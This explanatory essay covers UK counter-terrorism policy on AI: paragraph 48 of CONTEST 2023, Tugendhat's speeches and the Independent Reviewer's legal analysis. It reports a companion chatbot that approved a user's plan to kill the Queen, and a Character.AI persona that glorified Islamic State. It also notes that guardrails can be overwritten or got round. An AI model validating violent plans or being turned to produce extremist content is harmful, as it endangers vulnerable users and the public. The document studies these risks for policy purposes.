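# Tom Tugendhat, AI and terrorism in the UK's 2023 CONTEST strategy

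## CONTEST, the Security Minister and AI before July 2023

CONTEST, the British government's counter-terrorism strategy, dates from 2003. The Home Office, the interior ministry, published a revised version on 18 July 2023. Suella Braverman then headed the department as Home Secretary, and Tom Tugendhat served under her as Security Minister. In paragraph 48, the Home Office warned that terrorists were likely to exploit artificial intelligence (AI). By then, a young man who had told a chatbot of his plan to kill the Queen had pleaded guilty, and Tugendhat had given a speech on the dangers of AI in which he barely mentioned terrorism.

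### The strategy and its refresh

The government had CONTEST in place from 2003 and published details of it in 2006. In March 2007 the Prime Minister made the Home Secretary accountable for coordinating the strategy, according to the UK government's *The United Kingdom's Strategy for Countering International Terrorism* (2009). That edition dealt with international terrorism, by which ministers chiefly meant al-Qa'ida and those who shared its ideology. CONTEST now covers terrorism of every ideology, except for Northern Ireland-related terrorism inside Northern Ireland, which has a separate strategy. New editions followed in 2011, 2018 and 2023. The Home Office's *CONTEST 2023 Factsheet* (2023) calls the 2023 text the fourth iteration, but the department had already given that number to the 2018 edition. Counting from 2006, the 2023 edition is the fifth published.

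CONTEST has always had four strands of work, the "four Ps", and the Home Office's *Counter-terrorism strategy (CONTEST) 2023* (2023) gives examples of each. Prevent aims to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. A teacher worried about a pupil can make a referral, and if the police see a risk of radicalisation, a local authority panel can offer the pupil voluntary support. Panels took on 804 of the 6,406 referrals in the year to March 2022. Under Pursue, MI5, the domestic intelligence service, and the counter-terrorism police detect and disrupt plots. They had about 800 investigations open at any one time in 2023. Protect makes attacks harder to carry out, for instance through controls on chemicals used in home-made explosives. Prepare is for attacks that are not stopped, and includes joint exercises for police, fire and ambulance crews.

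After five attacks in London and Manchester killed 36 people in 2017, Theresa May, then Prime Minister, ordered a review. It led to the Home Office's *CONTEST* (2018), the edition that the 2023 strategy replaced. The 2018 strategy ranked Daesh (the Islamic State group) as the most significant terrorist threat. The department promised to intervene earlier against plots and to share more of MI5's information with local authorities. The strategy's priorities included machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data, as a tool for screening at the border. It covered three years, so its planning period had ended by 2022.

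On 30 October 2022, less than eight weeks after Tugendhat took office, the government announced a "wholesale refresh" of its counter-terrorism strategy. The UK government's *Review of government counter-terror strategy to tackle threats* attributed the refresh to a shift towards "self-initiated terrorists", who act independently of organised groups and justify violence with increasingly personal ideologies. Tugendhat's statement in the announcement was more general: "as the nature of terrorism continues to evolve and endure, so must we." Matt Jukes, the head of Counter Terrorism Policing, spoke of fragmented ideologies and the reach of online hatred into young people's lives, but neither he nor Tugendhat mentioned AI.

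The shift towards self-directed attackers had been under way for years. In 2009 the government already listed "self-starting" networks and lone individuals among the main sources of the threat, and lone actors carried out three of the five attacks of 2017. In July 2023 the Home Office wrote that for more than a decade every terrorist attack in the UK had come from individuals or small groups without direction or material support from an organisation. Such attackers leave investigators less to find, since there may be no handler's messages to intercept and no cell to infiltrate. They also have no recruiter or trainer beside them, and much of the later argument about AI concerns whether a program could fill either role.

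### Who answers for what

The Home Secretary leads the counter-terrorism response and is responsible for CONTEST as a whole. In 2023 the National Security Council, a committee of ministers under the Prime Minister, was above her and agreed the strategy's objectives and oversaw its funding. The Security Minister supports the Home Secretary. The Home Office's *Minister of State (Minister for Security)* lists the post's duties, which include terrorism, hostile states, cyber crime, economic crime and organised crime, all "on behalf of the Home Secretary".

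Tugendhat was Security Minister from 6 September 2022 to 5 July 2024 and attended cabinet. The UK government's *The Rt Hon Tom Tugendhat MBE VR MP* records that he had served as an army intelligence officer in Iraq and Afghanistan and chaired the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee for five years. His experience was more in the army and foreign policy than in technology. Dan Jarvis has held the post since 21 July 2026, according to the UK government's *Minister of State (Security Minister)*.

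A team of officials, the CONTEST Unit, produced the 2023 strategy with contributions from the police, the intelligence agencies and others, and Braverman signed the foreword. Tugendhat announced the refresh and shared responsibility for the policy, but the strategy's statements on AI and terrorism are the government's, and it is a mistake to quote them as his.

The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is outside this chain of command. The reviewer is a lawyer with clearance to see secret material and reports every year on how the Terrorism Acts work in practice. According to the office's website, the reports go to the Home Secretary or the Treasury and then before Parliament. The reviewer can recommend a new offence but cannot create one, and does not investigate individual complaints. The Home Office pays a daily rate for this part-time work, and the reviewer continues to practise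 from private chambers.

The annual review of terrorism legislation dates from 1984, when ministers wanted Parliament to be better informed before it renewed emergency powers. Jonathan Hall KC, who later examined what chatbots might mean for terrorism law, became Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation in May 2019. He held the office until November 2026 and was succeeded by Rupert Jones, according to the Independent Reviewer's history of the role.

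### A chatbot and a crossbow

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound from patterns it has learned in training data. A large language model is a generative AI model that works in text. Developers train it on enormous quantities of writing to predict which words come next, and it builds its answers from these predictions. Developers usually add guardrails, which are limits meant to stop the model from producing harmful output such as bomb-making instructions. A chatbot is any program that holds a conversation with its user. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, runs on large language models and was released a month after the government announced the CONTEST refresh.

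Companion chatbots, which are designed to keep the user company as a friend or romantic partner, existed before ChatGPT. One of them, on an app called Replika, became part of the British case that people cite most often in discussions of AI and political violence.

At about 8:10 on Christmas morning 2021, a police officer met Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, walking through the private grounds of Windsor Castle in a metal mask, carrying a loaded crossbow with the safety catch off. Chail told the officer, "I am here to kill the Queen," and dropped the weapon when ordered to. The *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), delivered after six days of psychiatric evidence, give the fullest account of what led him there.

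Chail said he wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British-commanded troops fired on an Indian crowd. He had visited the city with his family in 2018. He told a psychiatrist that he had formed the plan early in 2021. That spring he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and looked into joining the Grenadier Guards, partly to get close to the royal family. He also came to think of himself as a Sith Lord, a villain from the Star Wars films. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, before he joined Replika on 2 December and created a companion he called Sarai.

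Within days he was telling the chatbot that he was an assassin and asking whether it still loved him. On 11 December he said that he would probably die carrying out his purpose. The chatbot replied that it wanted to prevent that, and that his purpose was to live. Two days later he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it answered that it did not think so. On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, and it replied that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he said he would die the next day. The chatbot answered that it would never let that happen, but also agreed that the two of them would be united in death.

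Chail at times doubted the chatbot's love. On 18 December he wrote, "You love me because it's your programming," and the chatbot described itself as "a robot through and through". The next day it wrote that the love was real.

Hilliard heard from three psychiatrists, who disagreed about the diagnosis. Dr Brown and Dr Hafferty, who had treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had been psychotic at the time. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution instructed, thought he was a lonely and naive young man who could still tell that he was talking to software. Brown and Blackwood differed less about the chatbot's effect. Brown said that Chail, lonely and suicidal, would have been especially vulnerable to the encouragement it appeared to have given him. Blackwood thought its supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions. Chail told Brown that the prospect of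 joining Sarai after death was quite a big motive.

The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas Day, and perhaps as early as September. He described Chail's belief that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot as delusional. Chail had reported imaginary figures since he was sexually abused as a child, and he came to identify one of them, a female figure, with Sarai. But the judge held that Chail's responsibility was still significant, because the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness and "was not itself a product" of it. By the same dates, the idea also came before the chatbot. Hilliard recorded what the doctors said about encouragement but made no finding of his own that the chatbot had caused the crime.

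The judge did accept that Chail abandoned the plan because he remembered Sarai's words, a point most retellings leave out. Chail told the police that, while hiding in the grounds, he had remembered being told that his purpose was to live, and had then walked out to give himself up. The same program had earlier approved the attack, and nothing in the exchanges suggests that it understood what either reply might lead to.

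On 5 October 2023 Hilliard sentenced Chail to a total of nine years in custody and a further five on licence. Of the nine years, 44 months were for attempting to injure or alarm the Sovereign, an offence under the Treason Act 1842, though people often describe the whole term as a sentence for treason. Another 48 months were for making threats to kill, in a video Chail sent to his sister and about thirty other people, and 16 were for carrying the crossbow. Under a hybrid order he was to stay at Broadmoor until he was well enough for prison. His was the first treason conviction in the UK since 1981, according to ITV News' *Man who took crossbow onto Windsor Castle grounds to 'kill Queen' jailed* (2023).

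The headline of Melley's (2023) Associated Press report on the sentencing, *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II*, states as fact what the psychiatrists had put more cautiously. The Metropolitan Police's Counter Terrorism Command investigated, but this was not a terrorism case in law. The Crown Prosecution Service's *CPS authorises charges against armed Windsor Castle intruder* lists no charge under the Terrorism Acts, and Chail had written in his journal that he was an assassin and not a terrorist. The case is good evidence that a companion chatbot can go along with a violent plan when the user is ill and alone, but poor evidence that it can give a user such a plan.

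### Tugendhat at CYBERUK

Chail had pleaded guilty in February 2023. Tugendhat did not mention the case when he spoke in Belfast that April at CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference. Much of his *Security Minister CYBERUK speech* concerned ransomware, Russian hackers and the help he wanted from business. He turned to AI near the end, joking that ChatGPT had not written the speech and would have done it better. He said large language models were not thinking yet and described what they did as "more pattern recognition and repetition than real thought". But he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people across most kinds of mental work, was looking more achievable, and he then spoke of "super intelligent computers" as if the two were the same.

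The present dangers Tugendhat named reflected his brief, which included cyber crime and state threats. He said AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and simpler by automating the search for weak points in a system, and could already help to commit fraud. Language models could imitate credible news sources and spread misleading stories at huge scale, and deepfakes (realistic fake images and video) would become a greater danger to democracy as they improved. He could also imagine AGI "coding weapons" further in the future. Among the benefits, he mentioned AI's use in Ukraine to spot malicious Russian activity and its promise for finding adults who groom children online.

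Tugendhat said he understood the calls to stop AI development altogether, but he rejected them. "The genie won't go back in the bottle," he said, any more than Parliament could legislate against mathematics. He added that Vladimir Putin had said whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that China had the data and the determination to compete. His argument about rivals is stronger than his comparison with mathematics, which is weak because governments do restrict technologies whose principles everybody knows. The fear that a country that stops will fall behind is harder to answer without an international agreement, a possibility he did not discuss.

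Tugendhat instead wanted a "national mission" to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match human values and interests. He thought that before AGI arrived, Britain had to be confident that people could control it safely. This was an unusually direct statement of the problem for a Home Office minister in spring 2023, though he attached no budget, law or institution to it.

In the speech, Tugendhat listed terrorists with states and criminals among the country's cyber adversaries, and he spoke of terrorism, state threats and organised crime coming together online. Both remarks came well before the passage on AI. In that passage he did not mention terrorist propaganda, radicalisation or attack planning, the uses of AI that the Home Office set out three months later in paragraph 48.

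## What the 2023 strategy and Tugendhat said about AI and terrorism

The government's warning about AI and terrorism is three sentences long. It is paragraph 48 of the Home Office's *Counter-terrorism strategy (CONTEST) 2023 (accessible)* (2023), which has 183 numbered paragraphs before its annexes. AI is named in only one other paragraph of the main text, on training exercises. Opposition MPs complained the next day that the government had described a threat without proposing anything concrete to meet it, and they were right that the strategy itself contains no such proposal.

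### Paragraph 48, claim by claim

The paragraph opens with the economy, where the Home Office described AI as among the fastest growing "deep technologies", defined in a footnote as engineering advances that need long development or a lot of capital before anyone can sell them. The only other footnote refers to the government's 2021 National AI Strategy, which came out before ChatGPT. The paragraph gives no source for its claims about terrorists. The Home Office may have based them on secret intelligence, but it cited no case and gave no date by which it expected any of this to happen.

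The broadest claim is that terrorist activity could become "more sophisticated with less effort". In paragraph 51 the Home Office made much the same point about new technology in general, which can let amateurs do experts' work. The department's casualty figures show why this might matter. Attackers used bladed or blunt weapons in almost 80% of domestic attacks from 2018 on, yet explosives account for 74 of the 99 deaths in domestic attacks between January 2005 and July 2023. AI that helped even a few would-be knife attackers build bombs could raise the death toll. But all 74 people died in two attacks, the London bombings of 7 July 2005 and the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017, and the other explosives attacks in the count killed none of their victims. A bomber needs materials, practice and luck as well as instructions, and the Home Office did not say which of them AI would supply.

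The Home Office thought terrorists were likely to use AI to "create and amplify radicalising content, propaganda and instructional materials". A generative model can write a pamphlet or make an image, but spreading it takes accounts, an audience and a platform that will carry it. Terrorist groups had a motive to automate the production of propaganda, because Daesh's media output was at "historic lows" and al-Qa'ida's propaganda had declined in volume and impact. But old propaganda was still dangerous. The Home Office singled out *Inspire*, the English-language magazine of al-Qa'ida's branch in the Arabian Peninsula, for both its ideology and its instructions. More material may change little where effective material is already easy to find online.

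Instructional material is information useful for preparing an attack, and possessing it can be a crime. According to the Home Office, people could already find bomb-making instructions online. Unlike a manual, a chatbot might also answer follow-up questions and correct mistakes. But paragraph 48 lists instructions alongside propaganda, as things for terrorists to produce and spread, and does not describe a lone sympathiser asking a commercial chatbot for help.

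The paragraph does not mention chatbots. The Home Office considered how terrorists might use AI on an audience, whereas Chail had talked to a companion app with no terrorist behind it. In paragraph 37, officials reported more targeted efforts to give "encouragement, advice and guidance" to people already living in a target country. A chatbot can also offer all of these, but the department did not make that connection.

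The last threat, that terrorists would use AI "to plan and commit attacks", is the vaguest. Planning could mean anything from looking up a train timetable to choosing a target. Committing an attack with AI suggests a self-steering drone, or perhaps a cyberattack, but the Home Office gave no example. In an annex, it described the country's first police capability against small drones without mentioning AI.

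The Home Office also wrote in 2023 that AI "could radically speed up the process of threat detection". It had been more certain in the 2018 edition of CONTEST, where it predicted that AI "will allow us to filter and identify crucial information faster than ever" and imagined pairing it with quantum computing to sort large datasets. That edition's discussion of technology mentioned AI only as a help to the authorities. Officials then associated terrorists with digital communications, encryption, cryptocurrencies and drones. According to Computer Weekly, the Home Office assessed terrorists' technical capability as low in a 2018 passage on cyber terrorism.

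The 2018 edition included a useful rule of thumb, that terrorists tend to adopt new technologies at the same pace as society as a whole. On that basis, the public's rapid uptake of ChatGPT was reason enough to expect some terrorist use by mid-2023, so the prediction in paragraph 48 was a safe one. The Home Office left open the harder question of how much difference the technology would make to terrorists.

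One of the strategy's six paragraphs on technology (46 to 51) is about AI. The Home Office described the other dangers mostly in the present tense. It wrote that copies of live-streamed attacks were spreading across online services, and that end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, was making it easier for terrorists to communicate unseen. In paragraph 47, it said that terrorists use technology to publicise attacks, radicalise people and obtain weapons and money. Paragraph 48 mostly applies that list to AI, and its new point is about saving effort.

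### What the government proposed to do

The half of the strategy that sets out the response contains no measure specific to terrorist use of AI. Only one paragraph in that half, paragraph 133, mentions AI, and it is about the emergency services. After the Manchester Arena Inquiry called for better rehearsal of the response to an attack, the Home Office promised to use virtual reality and AI in its exercises.

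In paragraph 147 of the strategy, the government says it will work with other countries, companies, think tanks and academics to understand how new technologies affect the terrorist threat, and will "adapt our policies" accordingly. This covers AI by implication, as it does any new technology, but the paragraph gives no deadline, budget or named official. In paragraph 99, the government promises to invest in data and analysis to detect threats early. A footnote mentions the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with an initial £100 million. Its job was to develop the safe and reliable use of foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many purposes. This work covered the whole economy, and counter-terrorism was at most a small part of it.

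To deal with terrorist material online, the government relied on the Online Safety Bill, which was still before Parliament. The bill would require technology companies to prevent, identify and remove illegal content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce the duty (paragraphs 82 and 148). The government had promised online safety legislation "at the earliest opportunity" in the 2018 edition of the strategy, so its main plan for dealing with AI-made propaganda predated ChatGPT. It also committed to keep working with companies directly and through bodies such as Tech Against Terrorism, which helps platforms deal with terrorist material (paragraph 148).

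These measures work better against some of the threats in paragraph 48 than others. A platform can take down a propaganda video whether a person or a program made it. Since 2015 a police unit had got more than 124,000 pieces of terrorist content removed, and there was no reason to exempt AI-made items. Removal works less well against instructions or encouragement that a chatbot gives one user in private, because nobody has posted anything for moderators or police to find.

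The Home Office had called the misuse of AI likely, so it should at least have said who would watch for it. It could also have proposed modest measures, such as asking developers to test their models for terrorist misuse or advising teachers about pupils who confide in chatbots. The lack of specific measures was partly defensible. CONTEST is a framework that officials apply to whatever threat appears, and many of its powers and programmes, from surveillance to Prevent referrals, do not depend on the tools a suspect uses. A strategy meant to last for years might also date quickly if it named products.

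### Labour's offence and the Commons exchange

Labour, then in opposition, proposed its own measure on 17 July 2023, the day before the strategy came out. In a speech at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, shadow home secretary Yvette Cooper promised to "criminalise those who purposefully train chatbots to spout terrorist material", according to the BBC's *Labour outlines law to ban training AI chatbot to spread terror*. She also wanted the intelligence agencies and police to look for ways to stop chatbots that incited violence or amplified extremist views, but did not say how.

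Cooper argued for the offence because she saw a loophole in the law. Encouraging terrorism was already a crime, but she thought blame was harder to establish when somebody used AI to do it (Lloyd, 2023, *Labour would make training AI to spread terrorism a criminal offence*). Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer, had said that June that the more autonomously a machine acts, the harder it is to prove that any human had the state of mind a crime requires. But he saw no case at that point for revisiting terrorism legislation.

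Labour's offence would have solved only part of the problem Hall identified. A person who deliberately trains a chatbot to promote terrorism has a guilty mind, and the new offence would make that person easier to prosecute, but it would not cover a company whose product accidentally encourages a violent user. Cooper cited the Windsor Castle case in support, but nobody had accused the makers of Chail's companion app of training it for terrorism. Lloyd's article also describes Chail as already sentenced, about eleven weeks before the judge sentenced him.

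On 19 July Holly Lynch, a shadow Home Office minister, asked an urgent question in the Commons, which obliges a minister to answer in person that day. Braverman answered it herself. Her opening statement said that technology brought both opportunity and risk but did not mention AI. Lynch quoted paragraph 48 back to her and reminded MPs that Labour had called for it to be an offence to train chatbots to radicalise people. "Concrete measures are woefully lacking in the update," she said, and asked how the government would tackle the problem.

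Braverman's reply was more specific about the danger than anything in the strategy. She said she was "particularly concerned about the rapid development and public deployment" of large language models such as ChatGPT. Their abilities, she said, were growing exponentially, and new ones emerged in ways that made the risks hard to anticipate or control. She also spoke of "the relative ease with which safeguards can be overwritten". She described these as risks to public safety and national security in general, and did not explain how a terrorist might exploit them.

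She was much less specific about remedies. She looked forward to dialogue with technology companies, experts and "like-minded nations", and mentioned a recent New Zealand meeting of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. She neither accepted nor rejected Labour's proposed offence.

Stuart McDonald, for the Scottish National Party, then said he was surprised by the strategy's "very limited reference" to the use of AI for radicalisation and instruction. He called the Windsor Castle attacker "a perfect example of someone being radicalised in that way". That overstates the chatbot's role, because the man had his plan and his crossbow before he started talking to it. McDonald still reasonably asked Braverman, the Home Secretary, whether she thought legislation was necessary and what she was doing. She responded to his point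 about compensation for victims and did not return to AI.

Press readers could easily have missed this. The Press Association's report, which the radio station LBC published as *Home Secretary ‘particularly concerned’ about rapid development of AI chatbots* (2023), puts Braverman's remarks on language models after both Lynch's and McDonald's questions, as if she were replying to both. In the Commons, she made those remarks before McDonald spoke.

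Later in the session the Labour MP Alex Davies-Jones asked what concrete plans the government had, apart from an Online Safety Bill that it had delayed and, in her view, watered down. Braverman replied that Davies-Jones "obviously has not read the document". She then listed the new Counter-Terrorism Operations Centre, which brings police and intelligence officers together in one place, the use of outside experts in investigations, and continued investment in threat assessment. All three are in the strategy, but none is a measure on AI. Braverman also cited the operations centre when two Conservative MPs asked about technology companies.

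Lord Sharpe of Epsom, a Home Office minister, took questions on the strategy in the House of Lords on 24 July. Peers asked about prisons, Prevent referrals, British children in Syria and the burden of new security duties on village churches, but none raised AI.

### How press and police received it

AI had not been prominent in the government's presentation of the strategy. Professional Security reported that Braverman launched it at Central Hall, Westminster, and stressed that attacks were becoming less predictable and harder to detect. According to the UK Parliament's *CONTEST, the United Kingdom’s Strategy for Countering Terrorism, 2023* (2023), her written statement to MPs referred to "accelerating advances in technology" without mentioning AI.

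The trade press was more interested, and Tech Monitor led with the Home Office's plans to use AI against terrorism. It quoted Braverman on the risk that terrorists could become "more sophisticated with less effort", which is the wording of paragraph 48. To show that the danger was already real, the site cited AI-generated news presenters in China, Kuwait and Russia and faked videos of the Russian and Ukrainian presidents. These examples of broadcasting and wartime disinformation show that the tools existed, but not that terrorists were using them.

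In the police response, a statement for Counter Terrorism Policing, Matt Jukes discussed older problems and did not name AI. He called the record number of children under arrest "particularly disturbing", then described technology as "part of our armoury as well as presenting new threats" and went on to encryption. *Renewed counter-terrorism strategy designed to “strengthen UK’s response”*, by Sims, quotes launch comments from Jukes, Braverman and James Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary, none of whom named AI there. It does not quote Tugendhat.

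### Tugendhat after the launch

Tugendhat (2023) discussed the refreshed strategy in *Security Minister speech at International Security Expo*, delivered to security companies on 26 September 2023. He called CONTEST the best approach in the world and repeated the official line that technological advances bring "both opportunities and risks". Much later in the speech, he turned to AI and the AI safety summit that Britain was about to host at Bletchley Park. He described AI as a generational challenge with effects on security at home and abroad, but he never connected it with terrorism.

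A likely reason appears in the speech, where Tugendhat said that terrorism had rightly been his predecessors' focus, but that hostile states had opened "a whole new dimension" and countering them was perhaps the most significant part of his own work. He spent more of the speech on the new National Security Act, foreign interference and security at public venues than on how terrorists might use software.

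A month later, Tugendhat had to address the subject directly when he was asked a parliamentary question by Dan Jarvis, then Labour's shadow security minister and now the holder of Tugendhat's old post. PublicTechnology's *Terrorism* reported that Jarvis asked whether the government was taking steps to prohibit the promotion of chatbots that encouraged users to commit terrorist acts. He distinguished chatbots programmed to do this from those that had learned it for themselves, whereas the offence Cooper had proposed covered only deliberate training.

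Tugendhat's reply of 24 October, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces in full, referred Jarvis to the government's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation and to the coming summit. It did not take up the distinction or announce a ban. He said the Home Office was considering how AI might affect different types of crime, including terrorism, and was "firmly committed to improving our understanding and tackling Generative AI technologies' impact on radicalisation". It talked regularly to companies developing generative AI about building in safety from the design stage, and was also engaging with the Independent Reviewer.

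Tugendhat went further than paragraph 48 by naming generative AI as a possible influence on radicalisation and saying that officials were talking to both its makers and Hall. But he described only study and discussion. Jarvis had asked whether the government would prohibit such chatbots, and the answer was, in effect, that it was not doing so yet.

On 31 October, the eve of the Bletchley summit, Tugendhat gave a speech on AI and crime at RUSI. *Fraud and AI* mentioned terrorism once, in a list of things that overlap with fraud. His examples were FraudGPT, a chatbot sold on the dark web whose sellers said it could draft convincing scam emails; a fake picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket, which had fooled Tugendhat; and faked audio of a politician that circulated before an election in Slovakia. He repeated his line from the CYBERUK speech that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle.

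His argument about fraud resembles the Home Office's claim about terrorism. He feared that individuals could use AI to run scams at the scale of organised gangs, so that the Artful Dodger "has coded up into Al Capone". If the fraudster is replaced with a lone attacker and the gang with a terrorist organisation, his argument matches the "more sophisticated with less effort" of paragraph 48, with a named product as an illustration. He acknowledged that relatively few AI-powered scams had come to light. The first of the three questions he left with his audience was how to build AI models "resilient to criminal intent". That question applies to bomb-making instructions as much as to phishing, though he did not draw the parallel himself.

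Tugendhat had said the Home Office was engaging with Hall, the Independent Reviewer, who by early 2024 wanted new legislation. The Naked Scientists' *AI chatbots found to endorse terrorism* reports that Hall told the *Telegraph* new laws were needed against chatbots that could radicalise their users. He called the Online Safety Act, which the 2023 strategy had relied on, "unsuited to sophisticated and generative AI". An undated EU Reporter article, written after Labour had announced its offence, quotes the government as "alert to the significant national security and public safety risks" and ready to deepen its work with "tech company leaders, industry experts and like-minded nations". Braverman had used almost the same words to Lynch in July 2023. The article does not attribute them to any minister, so they cannot be treated as Tugendhat's reply to Hall.

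## The Independent Reviewer's analysis of AI and terrorism law

Jonathan Hall's first criticism over AI, in 2023, was that developers had a "tech utopian" outlook and thought too little about how terrorists might use their products. OODA Loop quotes him as saying that developers needed "some horrible little 15-year-old neo-Nazi in the room with them" to show them what to defend against. The age was realistic, as British police arrested 42 children for terrorism in 2023. Hall was confident that every case had some connection with what the child had encountered online.

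### From a chatbot test to a case for new law

In January 2024 Hall wrote in the *Telegraph* about chatbots he had tried on Character.AI, a site where users design characters for other people to talk to. He wrote that one of them, Al-Adna, "did not stint in his glorification of Islamic State". He also made his own Osama bin Laden chatbot and found it very easy. His experiment is good evidence that a popular consumer product would glorify terrorism for somebody who went looking for it, but it is little evidence of whether such a character could win anybody over. Hall later stressed how far a chatbot follows its user, writing that a bin Laden bot will also provide a recipe for lemon sponge.

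*CONTEST in 2024* is the text of a speech that Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, gave in June 2024. He saw no reason to change the four Ps or to make the internet a fifth. But he said the Online Safety Act, on which the 2023 strategy had relied, "came too late for the great jump in Generative AI". He asked his audience to imagine a godlike chatbot version of Anders Breivik or Brenton Tarrant, two far-right mass murderers, and the influence it might have. He thought it made no sense to watch companies race for market share and think about a response only once the harm had spread.

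Hall went further that October in *Generative AI, Drones, and Terrorism* (2024), where he compared AI with cars and the internet. Terrorists drive cars into crowds, yet nobody proposes to ban cars, because manufacturers accept safety approvals and drivers need licences. The internet developed with few such rules, which Hall thought led to both real harm and moral panic. He thought the companies that train large language models were more like car makers, because there are few of them and most accept that their product is dangerous. He saw app makers and users, who can alter or get round a model's guardrails, as more like the internet. He suspected that "no amount of upstream regulation" of the big developers could have stopped him from making his bin Laden chatbot.

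The comparison supports rules for developers better than it supports new crimes, but Hall wanted both standards and up-to-date terrorism law. He acknowledged a weakness in his case, the "as yet unproven assumption" that terrorist words and images cause violence. He also said AI might accidentally do some good, because people who know about deepfakes may stop believing genuine execution videos.

### Seven kinds of harm

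The full analysis is in an annex to Hall's *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*. The report came out in July 2025, later than he wanted, and largely describes AI as it was in 2024. It leaves out autonomous weapons and AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

Hall began with paragraph 48 of CONTEST, where he found two categories of risk, making and spreading propaganda and instructions, and planning and committing attacks. He divided the harm into seven categories himself. He also wanted to avoid treating AI purely as a terrorist's tool, because many recent suspects, especially children, had looked for extreme material themselves. This let him consider lonely users and chatbots, both of which the Home Office had left out.

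Hall's legal tests were mostly existing offences. The Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to publish a statement that encourages terrorism (section 1) or to circulate a terrorist publication (section 2). The Terrorism Act 2000 prohibits inviting support for a proscribed (banned) organisation or recklessly expressing support for it (section 12), and displaying images that suggest the person belongs to it or supports it (section 13). Hall called these the "documentary offences".

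Hall thought these offences deal adequately with what he called propaganda productivity, the use of AI to translate, illustrate and produce material faster. Somebody who publishes a translated al-Qa'ida magazine is equally guilty whether they translated it with AI or a dictionary. Hall thought cheap translation and artwork would greatly help propagandists, though large amounts of machine-made text might put readers off. Plenty of terrorist propaganda, including many pictures of atrocities, falls outside these offences regardless of how it is made. He saw no reason to widen them just because there might be more of it.

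Hall uses the term "propaganda innovation" for new forms of propaganda, such as deepfakes of dead killers or immersive re-enactments of attacks. The same four sections apply to it. Hall decided that such material was not persuasive enough to justify a broader law, since the far-right cult of attackers as "saints" was already extremely persuasive without AI.

Propagandists use AI to evade moderation, disguising or multiplying material so that platforms' automatic filters miss it. Hall called this "a clear and present danger". The documentary offences still apply to the content, and the disguise may help to prove intent. But evading a filter is not itself a crime, and Hall did not think it should be, because a platform's rules may be foolish or objectionable.

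Attack facilitation means practical help for an attacker, and Hall thought terrorism law covered it "generously". Under section 5 of the 2006 Act, any conduct in preparation for terrorism is an offence if done with the necessary intent. Section 57 of the 2000 Act covers articles held for a terrorist purpose, which can include a computer, and section 58 covers information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A model specially adapted to give such information could itself fall under section 58. One gap is in the training offences, which are framed around a human trainer and so do not cover a person who teaches himself with an ordinary chatbot. Hall expected any benefit to attackers to be "incremental rather than dramatic", and greatest for those acting alone. He also foresaw fewer prosecutions under section 58, since a person who can ask a chatbot has less need to keep a manual.

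He classed new methods of attack, such as biological, chemical or cyber weapons, as attack innovation. Developing them would take skills and often a laboratory as well as a model, and section 5 already applies to anyone who tries. Rules about what developers may train a model on fall outside terrorism law.

Social degradation, the last of the seven, is the use of disinformation to set groups against one another and destroy trust in public bodies. Hall thought AI might eventually have its greatest impact here, but he saw no role for terrorism law because the link between a false story and an attack is too indirect. In some cases prosecutors could use the offence of stirring up racial hatred, in section 19 of the Public Order Act 1986, or the new foreign interference offence if somebody acted for a foreign state.

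Hall considered chatbot radicalisation "legally the most difficult topic", and the existing offences barely apply to this kind of harm. A chatbot is always available and its replies are patient and friendly, so a lonely person with nobody to contradict it could be drawn into what he called a closed loop. He knew of only one case in the world, Jaswant Singh Chail's, in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed an attack with its user.

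### The wicked child

Hall compared generative AI to a "wicked child", able to do harm but too young to be held responsible for it. When a child does wrong, people look for a responsible adult, but they may not find one when a chatbot causes harm.

Suppose a man at home asks a character in a chatbot app about Islamic State, and it praises the group and urges him to support it. A human recruiter who said the same thing to him could be guilty under section 12, which does not require publication. The chatbot cannot be guilty of any offence because it is not a person. Nor, in law, can anyone conspire with it or encourage it to commit a crime.

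The man has committed no documentary offence either, even if he encouraged the character, because no other person saw the conversation. He would break the law only if he prepared an attack or obtained instructional material.

The character's maker would probably also escape liability. Training a program is not the same as making a statement, and the maker could not know exactly what the character would say. The Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to encourage or assist somebody else's crime, but the man's conversation was not a crime, so there was nothing to assist. By Hall's reasoning, this holds even for a maker who designed the character to radicalise lonely people. He considered whether a developer who knows of misuse has a duty to stop it, as a man who starts a fire with a dropped cigarette has a duty to deal with it. No court had applied that duty to a tool for producing words,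 and he thought it "highly doubtful" that one would.

The company that hosts the app is in a similar position. Section 2 covers services that give people access to terrorist publications, but Hall read this as meaning publications that already exist, not text a program generates on request. A host may have duties under the Online Safety Act, but Ofcom enforces these, and breaching them is not a terrorism offence.

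If the character posts in a public group instead, other people can see the praise. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the person who prompted the character understood what it would say. Hall thought they might be able to prove this under section 13 in a simple case, such as a user who declares his love for Hamas and asks a chatbot for the organisation's flag to show his friends.

### What Hall would punish

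Hall's main test was remoteness, meaning that the further a person's conduct is from any attack, the weaker the case for calling that person a terrorist. He ruled out liability for people who run data centres, gather the huge datasets behind general models or make general models with poor guardrails. He compared these models to knives, which have many ordinary uses. Removing a model's guardrails also seemed too remote to him, unless somebody did it specifically to produce terrorist content. He would consider prosecuting people who supply a dataset tailored to terrorism, train a chatbot for it or build a plug-in that turns a harmless model to that use.

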